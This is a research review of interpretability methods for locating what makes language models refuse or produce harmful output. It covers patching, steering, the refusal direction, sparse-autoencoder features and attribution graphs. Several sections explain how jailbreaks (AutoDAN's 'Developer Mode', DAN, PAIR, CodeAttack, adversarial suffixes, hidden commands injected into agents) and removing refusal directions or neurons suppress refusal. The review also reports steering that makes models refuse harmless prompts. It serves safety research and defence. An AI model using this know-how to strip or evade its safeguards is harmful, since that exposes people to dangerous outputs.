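If Y is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, a component that needs a partner has a first score of 0 and a second score of 1. For a component with a backup, the scores are 1 and 0. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the second score minus the first the interaction. It is +1 for the component that needs a partner and −1 for the one with a backup. The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Transformers are prone to interactions because the residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers combine that information with the component's output.

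The interaction disappears if the later layers respond linearly, and it tends to grow with the distance between the two runs' activations. On a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, GPT-2's attention heads ranked almost identically on the two measures (rank correlation 0.996). On a task with less similar prompts, the correlation fell to 0.15 in one model. Copying in one head in GPT-2 small raised the logit difference by 2.575, but taking that head out lowered the difference by only 0.294. A claim that a component is "the most important" for a behaviour is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the direction of patching and the pair of prompts.

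### Quick estimates and links between components

A large model has too many components to patch one by one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output measure, *m*:

estimated effect = (source activation − target activation) · ∂m/∂(activation),

with the slope taken in the target run. This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it extends a straight line from the target run. It takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that yields slopes during training. If a patch would raise an activation by 3, and *m* rises by 0.5 for each unit, the estimate is 1.5.

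The estimate fails where the response isn't linear. For example, a neuron might output 0 until its input passes 1, and then output the excess. If its input is 0 in the target run and 3 in the source run, patching the input raises the neuron's output from 0 to 2. But the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Researchers often use attribution patching to pick candidates and then actually patch those, which corrects false positives but doesn't recover components the estimate missed, such as this neuron.

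Neither method shows how components are connected, because a patched activation can affect everything after it. Path patching isolates a single connection. To test whether component A directly affects component B, the researcher changes only A's contribution to B's input, holds every other component at its original value, and computes B's new output. Copying that result into a fresh run shows how much the connection matters to the model's output. This can distinguish a chain, in which A affects the model's output through B, from an arrangement in which A affects it directly and B only amplifies the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that these two cases look identical under ordinary patching. Path patching therefore gives more direct evidence of a pathway than finding several important components does.

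### Two searches for the components behind harmful output

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, applied mediation analysis to models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each harmful prompt had a harmless partner with a few words changed, such as a tutorial on making a book in place of one on making a bomb. They copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful run, and scored each component M by

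IE(M) = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched(M) − P_harmless|,

where each P is the probability distribution over the next token, and |P − Q| adds up the differences over the whole vocabulary. A positive score means that the patch brought the output closer to that of the harmless run.

The middle layers scored about zero, the late layers positive and the final layer negative. In the late layers, the effect came mainly from the MLPs, which scored around 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while attention mostly scored near zero. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late MLPs cause harmful generation and that a sparse set of neurons in the last layer acts as a gate. Steering the three highest-scoring layers improved the models' defence by about 4%.

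The evidence for this account is weak. Small blocks of neurons had effects of around one ten-thousandth, with no statistically significant peak in most models. The paper interprets this as a sign of sparsity, but an effect spread thinly over many neurons would give the same result. A component can also score highly without the model producing any harmful output. If a model refuses the bomb request, moving its output towards that of the book request makes it more compliant, so a high score could mark a component that helps the model refuse. It could also mark one that represents the topic. In the worked example, patching changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter" at two of the late layers. The paper treats this as a bypass of the safety guardrails, but neither word looks like the start of a refusal or of a bomb tutorial.

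The whole-layer results have another problem: the near-zero scores in the middle layers mean that the patches must have left much of the harmful run in place. Replacing the entire residual stream at every position, at any layer, would give later layers only values from the harmless run, so the output would match that run exactly.

Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, looked instead for what a model needs in order to refuse. They started with 500 harmful requests that three chat models always refused, changed the models in three ways, and had GPT-4o judge the full responses.

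| Change to the model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a block of consecutive layers | 92.8% | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| Zeroing selected neurons in all layers | 46.8% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Steering every layer towards harmless prompts | 92.8% | 94.2% | 96.0% |

The figures are the share of requests that then got a harmful response. For layers, a request counted if removing any one block of layers led to a response judged harmful, so a single mistake by the judge on any block was enough to count the request as a success. In Llama-2-7B, the blocks whose removal worked were mostly early. Layer 2 was in one of these blocks for about 76% of requests, and layers after the 13th almost never were.

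The paper's best-known claim is that only 1% to 2% of neurons have a causal influence on safety. To get this figure, Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier for each layer to predict safety from the activations, and kept the neurons whose weights had a z-score (the distance from zero in standard errors) beyond 2.5 in either direction. This selected 1.88% of neurons in one layer and 0.88% in another. But about 1.2% of values in any normal distribution have z-scores beyond 2.5, so the cutoff would select roughly this share even if no neuron were special. The causal evidence comes from zeroing all the selected neurons together, rather than changing them one at a time. It shows that the group matters, but not that each neuron in it does, or that the other 98% do not. Zeroing the same number of random neurons would show how much the selection contributed.

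Zhao and colleagues also repeated two of the interventions on separate groups of layers in Llama-2-7B. Zeroing the selected neurons in layers 2 to 8 produced harmful responses to 10.8% of requests, compared with 8.0% for layers 12 to 18 and 0.4% for layers 22 to 28. Steering the same groups succeeded on 66.8%, 58.4% and 54.8% of requests, respectively. Steering worked nearly as well in the late layers, where zeroing had almost no effect, so successful steering is poor evidence of which layers normally determine whether a model refuses.

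The two studies found that different layers matter, but they measured different things. One looked for patches that make the next token resemble the response to another prompt, and the other looked for parts whose removal stops refusals. Both sets of results would be consistent with a model that detects harm in its early layers and determines the wording of its response in the late ones.

### The limits of scoring the first token

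Ganguli and Moraffah scored only the next token, as many patching studies do. This takes little compute, requires no random sampling, and can detect an effect too small to change the chosen word. It also suits questions with one-word answers, like "Paris" or "Rome". Harmful replies are harder to capture this way, because "I" can begin "I can't help with that" or "I recommend starting with", and a model that starts to comply may still stop. In a reasoning model, the first token usually opens a chain of thought and may be little help in predicting the answer.

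The alternative is to patch once and let the model finish its response. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of instruction following, patches activations only while the model reads the prompt. After the model writes its full response, a program removes the reasoning and checks whether the final answer follows the instruction. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) takes two runs on the same prompt, one correct and one hallucinated, copies an activation from one to the other at a single step, and lets the model continue. The same design would suit a harmful request that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Both runs would concern the same topic, which avoids the ambiguity of comparing a request about bombs with one about books.

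Scoring whole answers requires a judge, and a yes-or-no verdict can hide a component that contributes a little, or make the one that happens to change the verdict look solely responsible. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest using continuous measures for exploring and reserving measures like accuracy for confirming a circuit already found.

An edit's effect on one decision may also weaken over a longer task. Yu and colleagues tested agents that read messages containing hidden commands from an attacker. At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, copying in a state from a run where the agent had obeyed such a command made 65.4% of previously resistant runs obey, compared with 5.6% for a random direction. But when they edited the state at a single position to prevent attacks, late-layer edits worked less well in longer tasks. Editing the states across the whole passage containing the command, or repeating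 the edit, reduced the attacks' success.

### States the model would not enter by itself

The most serious objection to all these methods is that the changed activation may never occur in normal use. The later layers still turn it into some output, but they may use connections that are inactive on real inputs, in which case the experiment has found a pathway that the intervention created.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily changing activations can push them outside their normal distribution. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, 1.41 from the origin. The paper also reports that three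 common techniques, including replacing the original activation with a sparse autoencoder's output, shift real activations away from their normal distribution.

Leaving the normal range does no harm if the later layers ignore the change. In another small example, though, the change produces a misleading result. A network sorts activations of four numbers into classes A and B, and assigns class A if any of three neurons fires. One of these neurons fires only if

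x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ > 0.

The normal activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The sum is zero or negative for all four, so this neuron never fires. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0), as in steering, gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the sum to 0.5 and makes the neuron fire. The network switches to class A as intended, but only because of a neuron that normally plays no part in recognising A. An intervention can also cause changes that appear only in other contexts, so success on the tested prompts does not rule out side effects.

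Grant and colleagues propose an extra training penalty for methods that learn which part of an activation to swap. The penalty pulls each altered activation towards the average of normal activations that should mean the same thing. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence between altered and normal activations without making the swaps less accurate. They caution that reducing this divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not remove it.

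Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had relied on them. Distance from normal activations was a poor warning sign of this reliance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures did worse than guessing in every model, because successes through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to normal activations than genuine successes did.

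In their own test, they look at the later layers instead. They rerun the model with each later neuron confined to the range it shows in ordinary runs that give the same output, and measure how much of the effect disappears. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside that range. This is only partly reassuring, because the tasks were about grammar and names, not safety, and the test detected at most 2.6% of cases in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

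Directions trained to make a swap succeed deserve more suspicion. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of such directions' successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. The birth-year experiment with Llama-2-7B used such a direction, so its success at changing the model's answer does not prove that the model itself uses that direction. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen reduced the share from nearly all to under 5% by penalising abnormal activity in later layers, but the success rate fell somewhat.

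### Damage to neighbouring prompts

Someone who only wants a safer model might not care whether an intervention uses a natural pathway, as long as it works without changing other behaviour. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested for such side effects. It collected 400 harmful responses from eight open models and evaluated four repair methods on four of those models. The paper calls the methods activation patching, but this report classes them as steering. AST pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt, and CAST does so only when the activations match a certain pattern. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push to how harmful the prompt seems, while AlphaSteer learns a push designed to leave harmless prompts unaffected.

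For each failure, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours kept the structure of the request, and five reused its dangerous words innocently. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the change in score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU (points) |
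|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |

CAST left the model's MMLU score almost unchanged but made the model refuse more than a quarter of the harmless neighbours, which a general test of ability would not have shown. More selective steering helps, but how much depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaSteer refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and still answered 94.2% of the harmless neighbours, while AST refused 95.6% and answered only 66.8%.

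The pattern of an intervention's mistakes also hints at what it responds to. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer caused few refusals of harmless prompts that reused dangerous words, but many refusals of harmless prompts with the same structure as the original request. Canesse and colleagues suggest that AlphaSteer had generalised from the request's form rather than its harmful words.

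## What interventions show about refusal

Researchers have studied refusal more than any other mediator of unsafe outputs. In 2024 a single direction seemed to account for it, but later work suggests the mechanism is more complicated.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations on harmful requests and subtracted the average on harmless ones:

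r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests.

They computed this difference at many layers and token positions and kept the one that controlled refusal best. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference, r, is then (2, 0). Adding r to the harmless average gives (3, 1), the harmful average. Removing the direction sets the part of an activation along r to zero, so (3, 1) becomes (0, 1).

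In all 13 models, adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. The direction was therefore sufficient for refusing harmless requests and necessary for refusing harmful ones. Removing it left general abilities mostly intact but lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In the example, removal overshoots the harmless average, so side effects may come from the kind of abnormal state described in the previous section.

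Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect and made no claim about what it represents. Their method could not determine this, because the harmful requests were also the ones the models refused. The direction r therefore contains both whatever separates harmful from harmless requests and whatever separates refusing from answering.

### Recognising harm and refusing

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, included harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn. Activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model went on to refuse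 at the second.

Each position yields its own direction, and adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues told their effects apart by following each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and telling the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it unchanged.

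This is good evidence that the directions differ, because they had different effects on the answer to the same question. The paper also concludes that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, but that is harder to establish this way, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word models use to refuse. The refusal direction could have kept the answer at "No" by promoting refusal words, whatever the model's judgement of harm.

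Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, so a monitor that measures the harmfulness signal can catch them. On Qwen2, such a monitor correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied more across categories of harm than refusal directions did.

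### Several directions and one point of failure

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained refusal directions instead of computing them by averaging activations. They rewarded a direction for causing refusals when added, and for making the model comply with harmful requests when removed without changing its replies to harmless ones. The trained directions controlled refusal about as well as the averaged ones and had smaller side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the averaged direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the trained one lowered it to 56.7.

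They then trained sets of directions at right angles to each other such that every mixture with non-negative weights also controlled refusal. These mixtures form a cone, which for two directions is a quarter of a plane. Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions, but the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

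The directions in a cone could all act on the same refusal mechanism, even if they are at right angles to each other, so a cone alone does not show that a model has several mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction at right angles to the averaged one and found that removing either weakened the other in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other (how closely the activations point in that direction) unchanged at every layer.

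Training for this property produced several directions that still controlled refusal, though each new one was less effective than the last. Removing four or more of them together jailbroke Gemma 2 2B more often than removing the averaged direction did. That supports the idea that the directions affect different parts of refusal, but two directions can pass the test and still affect the same later step. All of them were trained to produce the same target replies, which Wollschläger and colleagues list as a limitation.

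Liu and Chen's planted pathways give another reason for caution, since a trained direction can succeed through connections that the model does not normally use. One experiment partly addresses this concern by showing that text can move the model along the first independent direction. An automated search found suffixes that weakened this direction, and these suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. But the search was designed to find such text, so ordinary jailbreaks may not have the same effect.

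Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that removing the averaged direction alone was enough to make attacks far more successful in four models. Any other directions that support refusal did not take over when it was lost. Refusal may need several signals at once, like the component in the previous section that needs a partner. Alternatively, the averaged direction may already contain several of the others, because an average difference picks up everything that separates the two groups of requests.

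Coalson and Hong trained models to have backup refusal directions. In each of ten rounds, they found a refusal direction, removed it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse anyway. In the resulting Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to only 1%. When each training round removed only the newest direction, that share was 97%. The full method cut the average success rate of six attacks on five models from about 28% to 1.6%. The best competing defence cut it to 2.1%, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

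They also measured how much the attacks weakened each direction in the trained Llama model. The suffix attack GCG weakened the first five directions by only 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR, which uses a language model to keep rewriting a prompt, weakened the first two by 53% to 58% and the next three by 25% to 45%. No attack suppressed all five. The last five directions were almost inactive on every kind of prompt. The model still refused with all ten removed, so it must also have a way to refuse that none of them captures. Because this model was trained for redundancy, these figures are weak evidence of how much redundancy ordinary models have.

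Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests for things the model cannot do. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The style of the refusal differed more, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the directions for different kinds of abstention partly overlap.

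Removing a direction was more informative than adding one. Without the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of prompts that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities, or that treated it as human. Joad and colleagues attribute this pattern to a core of features shared by all refusals, with other features specific to a subject or style. Adding a direction can hide these differences because a strong enough push along any refusal direction activates the core.

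A feature may be active in nearly every refusal without causing it. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the refusal direction split into a set of features for polite, hedging and apologetic language. One apology feature was active in 97% of refusals, but strengthening it never made a reply open with an apology. A different feature produced the usual opening word and had the causal effect. Other models may have no such compact cause. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested single directions, subspaces, layers and attention heads, and found none that was responsible for refusal by itself in the models it covered.

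### Features that feed refusal

None of these directions explains what activates refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for earlier causes in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, they selected the features whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction. They then ranked these features by attribution patching, the quick estimate based on slopes, and kept a small set. Applying attribution patching to all features worked poorly because it considers only the next token and often picked features unrelated to refusal.

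Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for each of seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. Changing these shared features stopped refusals more often than changing the features specific to one category, even for requests in that category. Yeo and colleagues interpreted the shared features as representing refusal and the specific ones as representing kinds of harm that trigger it.

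To test that order, the researchers turned down the harm features and observed the refusal features. The suppression rate was 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they turned down random features. The probability that the reply would begin with "I" fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with at most 0.06 for random features. This is direct evidence of a causal link from harm to refusal, not just a correlation. But the search began with features resembling the refusal direction, so it would miss any that trigger refusal without resembling it.

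Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, tried to find the smallest set of features that a model needs to refuse a given request. They started with features near the refusal direction and tested them in small groups, dropping a group if disabling it barely changed the probability of "I", a common first word in refusals. Disabling the features that were left made Llama comply with about 70% of 861 harmful requests and Gemma with about 33%. Disabling the same number of random active features almost never made the models comply.

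Many of the features that seemed necessary were inactive on the prompts in question, including 77 of 110 in Llama. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, successful jailbreaks fell from about 600 to 372. They conclude that the inactive features are backups that switch on when others are removed.

In Llama, about 72% of these supposed backups switched on at the marker that opens every text. Attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones, so a feature that switches on at the marker cannot be detecting harm in the request that follows. It may be a side effect of the removal. Yeo and colleagues excluded the marker from their own search for a similar reason. In Gemma, the backups appeared at a wider range of tokens, so this objection applies less to that model.

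Prakash and colleagues then looked for features that work in combination, using a factorization machine. This is a classifier that scores a prompt from its feature activations x₁, x₂ and so on:

score = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩xᵢxⱼ.

The first sum counts each feature separately. The second adds a term for each pair of features that are both active. Each feature has a short vector v, and the product ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ sets how much the pair raises or lowers the score. After training the classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, the researchers selected features whose vectors resembled those of features already known to matter. Removing only the new features jailbroke Llama on 330 of 372 requests and Gemma on eight.

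Intervening on features chosen by a linear probe jailbroke Llama on only 101 requests, which Prakash and colleagues take as evidence that refusal features interact nonlinearly. But the comparison is uneven, because the factorization machine's features were selected for their similarity to known causes of refusal, while the probe's were selected only by the size of their weights. The classifier also learned which features together indicate a harmful prompt, which may not be the ones that together cause a refusal.

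Most of the features were hard to understand. Some concerned harm or violence, but most had descriptions that mentioned programming or punctuation. When three people labelled a sample of features by type of harm, their majority label matched the activation-based label only 13% of the time. Prakash and colleagues also cite a finding that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. A minimal set may therefore depend partly on which dictionary the researchers used.

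### Restoring refusal to a jailbroken prompt

The searches so far look for what makes a model refuse in general. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) ask why a particular jailbreak worked. Their method, LOCA, takes a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. It then looks for the fewest changes to the model's activations on the jailbreak that restore the refusal.

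The two prompts usually have different lengths, so LOCA first matches their tokens. It repeats or skips activations from the original request until there is one for each token of the jailbreak. If the request has 20 tokens and the jailbreak has 60, each activation from the request appears three times. The chat markers after the request are the same in both prompts, so LOCA matches them one to one.

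It then considers every pairing of a token with a feature at one layer. For each, it estimates how much closer the first word of the reply would come to the original refusal if the jailbreak's activation took the refused request's value along that feature's direction:

estimated change in D_KL = slope of D_KL along the feature × (refused value − jailbreak value).

Here D_KL compares the two prompts' probabilities for the first token of the reply. If D_KL falls by 2 for each unit increase in a feature, and the refused request has 0.5 more of that feature, the estimated change in D_KL is −2 × 0.5 = −1. LOCA makes the single change with the most negative estimate, then runs the model again and recomputes all the estimates before choosing the next, because changes affect each other. For example, if two features carry the same signal, changing the second adds little once the first has changed.

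On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored the refusal after about six changes on average. Two earlier methods, one by Yeo and colleagues and one by Lee, Breck and Arditi, usually failed even after 20 changes. Kumar and Ahuja attribute the gap to two shortcomings of the earlier methods, which average their estimates over all tokens and choose every change at once. Versions of LOCA with these shortcomings also did worse, which supports that explanation. But the earlier methods were designed to adjust features across a whole prompt, and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them to this task. LOCA needed about nine changes on Gemma-3-27B, ten on Qwen-3-8B and twelve on Gemma-2-2B, and it worked reliably only in later layers on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-8B.

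In Llama's early layers, most changes were to words and punctuation in the request. By the middle layers, they had shifted towards the chat markers after it. This fits the refusal trajectory, in which the signal starts near the harmful words and moves to later tokens. However, matching the tokens at random worked about as well as matching them in order. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens of a refused request share a safety signal. If so, a change at one token does not necessarily correct something the jailbreak did to the matching word.

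Kumar and Ahuja examined one jailbreak in detail. An AutoDAN prompt told Llama to act in a "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. The table lists, in order, the changes LOCA made at two layers. The last column gives the remaining distance from the original refusal.

| Layer | Token | What the feature responds to | Change | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "assistant" | harmful requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
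| 11 | closing bracket and full stop | requests to write code | −1.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 | "fabric", from "fabricating" | general text, no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | "assistant" | newsletters, cookies and logins | −0.39 | 2.71 |
| 3 | closing bracket and full stop | full stops in text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | full stop | the same feature | −1.20 | 0.77 |
| 3 | end-of-turn marker | harmless questions | +0.70 | 0.40 |

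At layer 11, two changes restored the refusal, and both are easy to interpret. The jailbreak had weakened a feature for harmful requests and strengthened one for coding requests, so its mention of a developer mode may have made the prompt look like a programming task. The features at layer 3 are much harder to interpret. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the model treated fabricating information as harmless, but the feature behind this reading responds to general text with no obvious theme. The last change restored the refusal by strengthening a feature for harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja conclude that they probably misunderstood this feature.

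LOCA's changes are sufficient to restore a refusal, but this does not prove that the jailbreak worked by making the opposite changes. A different set of changes might also restore the refusal. LOCA's set may not be the smallest either, because the method picks the best single change at each step and never goes back to try other combinations.

LOCA also has the weakness of scoring only the first token. In about 10% of eligible pairs on Llama, the refusal and the jailbroken reply began with the same word. One prompt on another model asked for a sequence of writing tasks and told the model to start with "I. Sonnet", so the harmful reply began with "I", as the refusal did. The two first-token distributions were then already close, which left LOCA little to correct. LOCA still did better than both earlier methods in a check of full replies on 50 Llama prompts.

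### Whether jailbreaks share a mechanism

Coalson and Hong provide some of the best evidence that different jailbreaks share a mechanism. They tested six different jailbreaks on ordinary models, and each usually weakened the averaged refusal direction, by as much as 83%. Arditi and colleagues had already found that an adversarial suffix did this in one model and also drew the model's attention away from the harmful request.

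*HARC* (2026) reaches a different conclusion by measuring the model's harmfulness and refusal signals separately while it reads the prompt. DAN, which tells the model to play a character without restrictions, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR pushed the harmfulness signal below zero while the refusal signal became active. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as code, suppressed both. The harmfulness signal returned while the model was writing its reply, but too late to change the outcome.

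The two studies' results for PAIR seem to conflict, since it weakened the refusal direction in one and activated refusal in the other. The studies may have measured different things. The averaged direction combines harmfulness with refusal, so a prompt that hides the harm can weaken it even if a separate refusal signal rises. The choice of model, layer and token could also contribute to the difference.

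A shared drop in activation along the refusal direction is weaker evidence than it appears that different jailbreaks use a single mechanism. Researchers choose this direction because it controls refusal, and a jailbreak counts as successful only if the model does not refuse. Most successful jailbreaks would therefore reduce this activation however they worked. They share this effect but could produce it through different earlier computations. Yeo and colleagues' results fit this view, since the features for particular harms varied by category while those closest to refusal were shared.

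Kumar and Ahuja go further and argue that each jailbreak may need its own explanation, because a strategy that works on requests about violence may fail on requests about cyberattacks. They often find a short explanation for a single prompt, but they interpret only one in detail and do not measure how often the same features recur. A more informative test would apply the changes that restore refusal for one jailbreak to others. If the changes worked across a whole family of attacks, such as those that disguise requests as code, one explanation could cover that family, even if it did not cover every jailbreak.

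## Tracing an output back through the model's features

An attribution graph starts from one token that the model wrote on one prompt, and shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to that token. In a patching or steering experiment, by contrast, the researcher has to choose which part of the model to change, and the experiment tests only that part. The method in *Circuit Tracing* has six steps: training a readable substitute for the MLPs, freezing the attention patterns on one prompt, computing each feature's contributions, pruning the graph, grouping similar features, and testing the result by intervention.

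### A readable substitute for the MLPs

MLPs are hard to trace through because their neurons are hard to interpret and their outputs are not a linear function of their inputs. A transcoder is a network that imitates an MLP using sparse features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can stand in for a step of the computation.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

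a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ.

E_ℓ is the encoder for layer ℓ, and D_{k→ℓ} is the decoder that carries features from layer k to layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true MLP outputs and penalizes having many active features.

Models often repeat and strengthen a signal from one layer to the next. A cross-layer transcoder shortens the graphs because each of its features can write to several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but less like the original model, and it hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features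 strengthened each other.

With 10 million features in place of the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training them, while *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used simpler per-layer transcoders on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

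### Building the graph

A substitute that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular output, so researchers correct it for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors (the numbers that rescale activations before each step) and the transcoder's error at every layer and position. They then fix the substitute's attention patterns and normalisation factors at the recorded values and add the errors back in, so that it gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Each error becomes an error node in the graph, alongside nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible output tokens.

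With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is how much the target's input rises for each unit of it. The weight comes from the model's and transcoder's parameters and the frozen patterns:

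w(s→t) = Σ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t, summed over the layers ℓ from the source's layer up to the one before the target's.

Here d_{s,ℓ} is the vector the source writes at layer ℓ, J_ℓ describes how the residual stream and frozen attention carry that vector to the target's layer and position, and e_t is the direction the target reads.

Suppose a feature for making weapons has an input of 3.0. A feature for bombs has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.3, so it contributes 1.2. A feature for the word "make" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.2, so it contributes 0.6. The remaining 1.2 comes from an error node, so the graph leaves 40% of the input unexplained.

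A source's share of the input does not determine the effect of removing it. The bomb feature supplied only 40% of the weapons feature's input, but if the weapons feature's threshold is 2.0, removing the bomb feature lowers the input to 1.8 and switches the weapons feature off completely. A feature can also make a negative contribution by suppressing another feature.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, *Circuit Tracing* takes the absolute size of each contribution and rescales the inputs to every node so that they add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the sum over all paths. If A is now the matrix of shares, the influences are

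B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

In the example, the bomb feature supplies 0.4 of the weapons feature's input. If the weapons feature supplies 0.5 of the output token's input, the bomb feature's influence along that path is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence. The default setting keeps about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of what the graph explained, but researchers can choose a different trade-off. On one prompt about an acronym, a strict setting left 27 nodes with a completeness score of 0.58, and a loose one left 236 with a score of 0.87. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that does not come from errors. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) kept the features that accounted for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that accounted for 95%.

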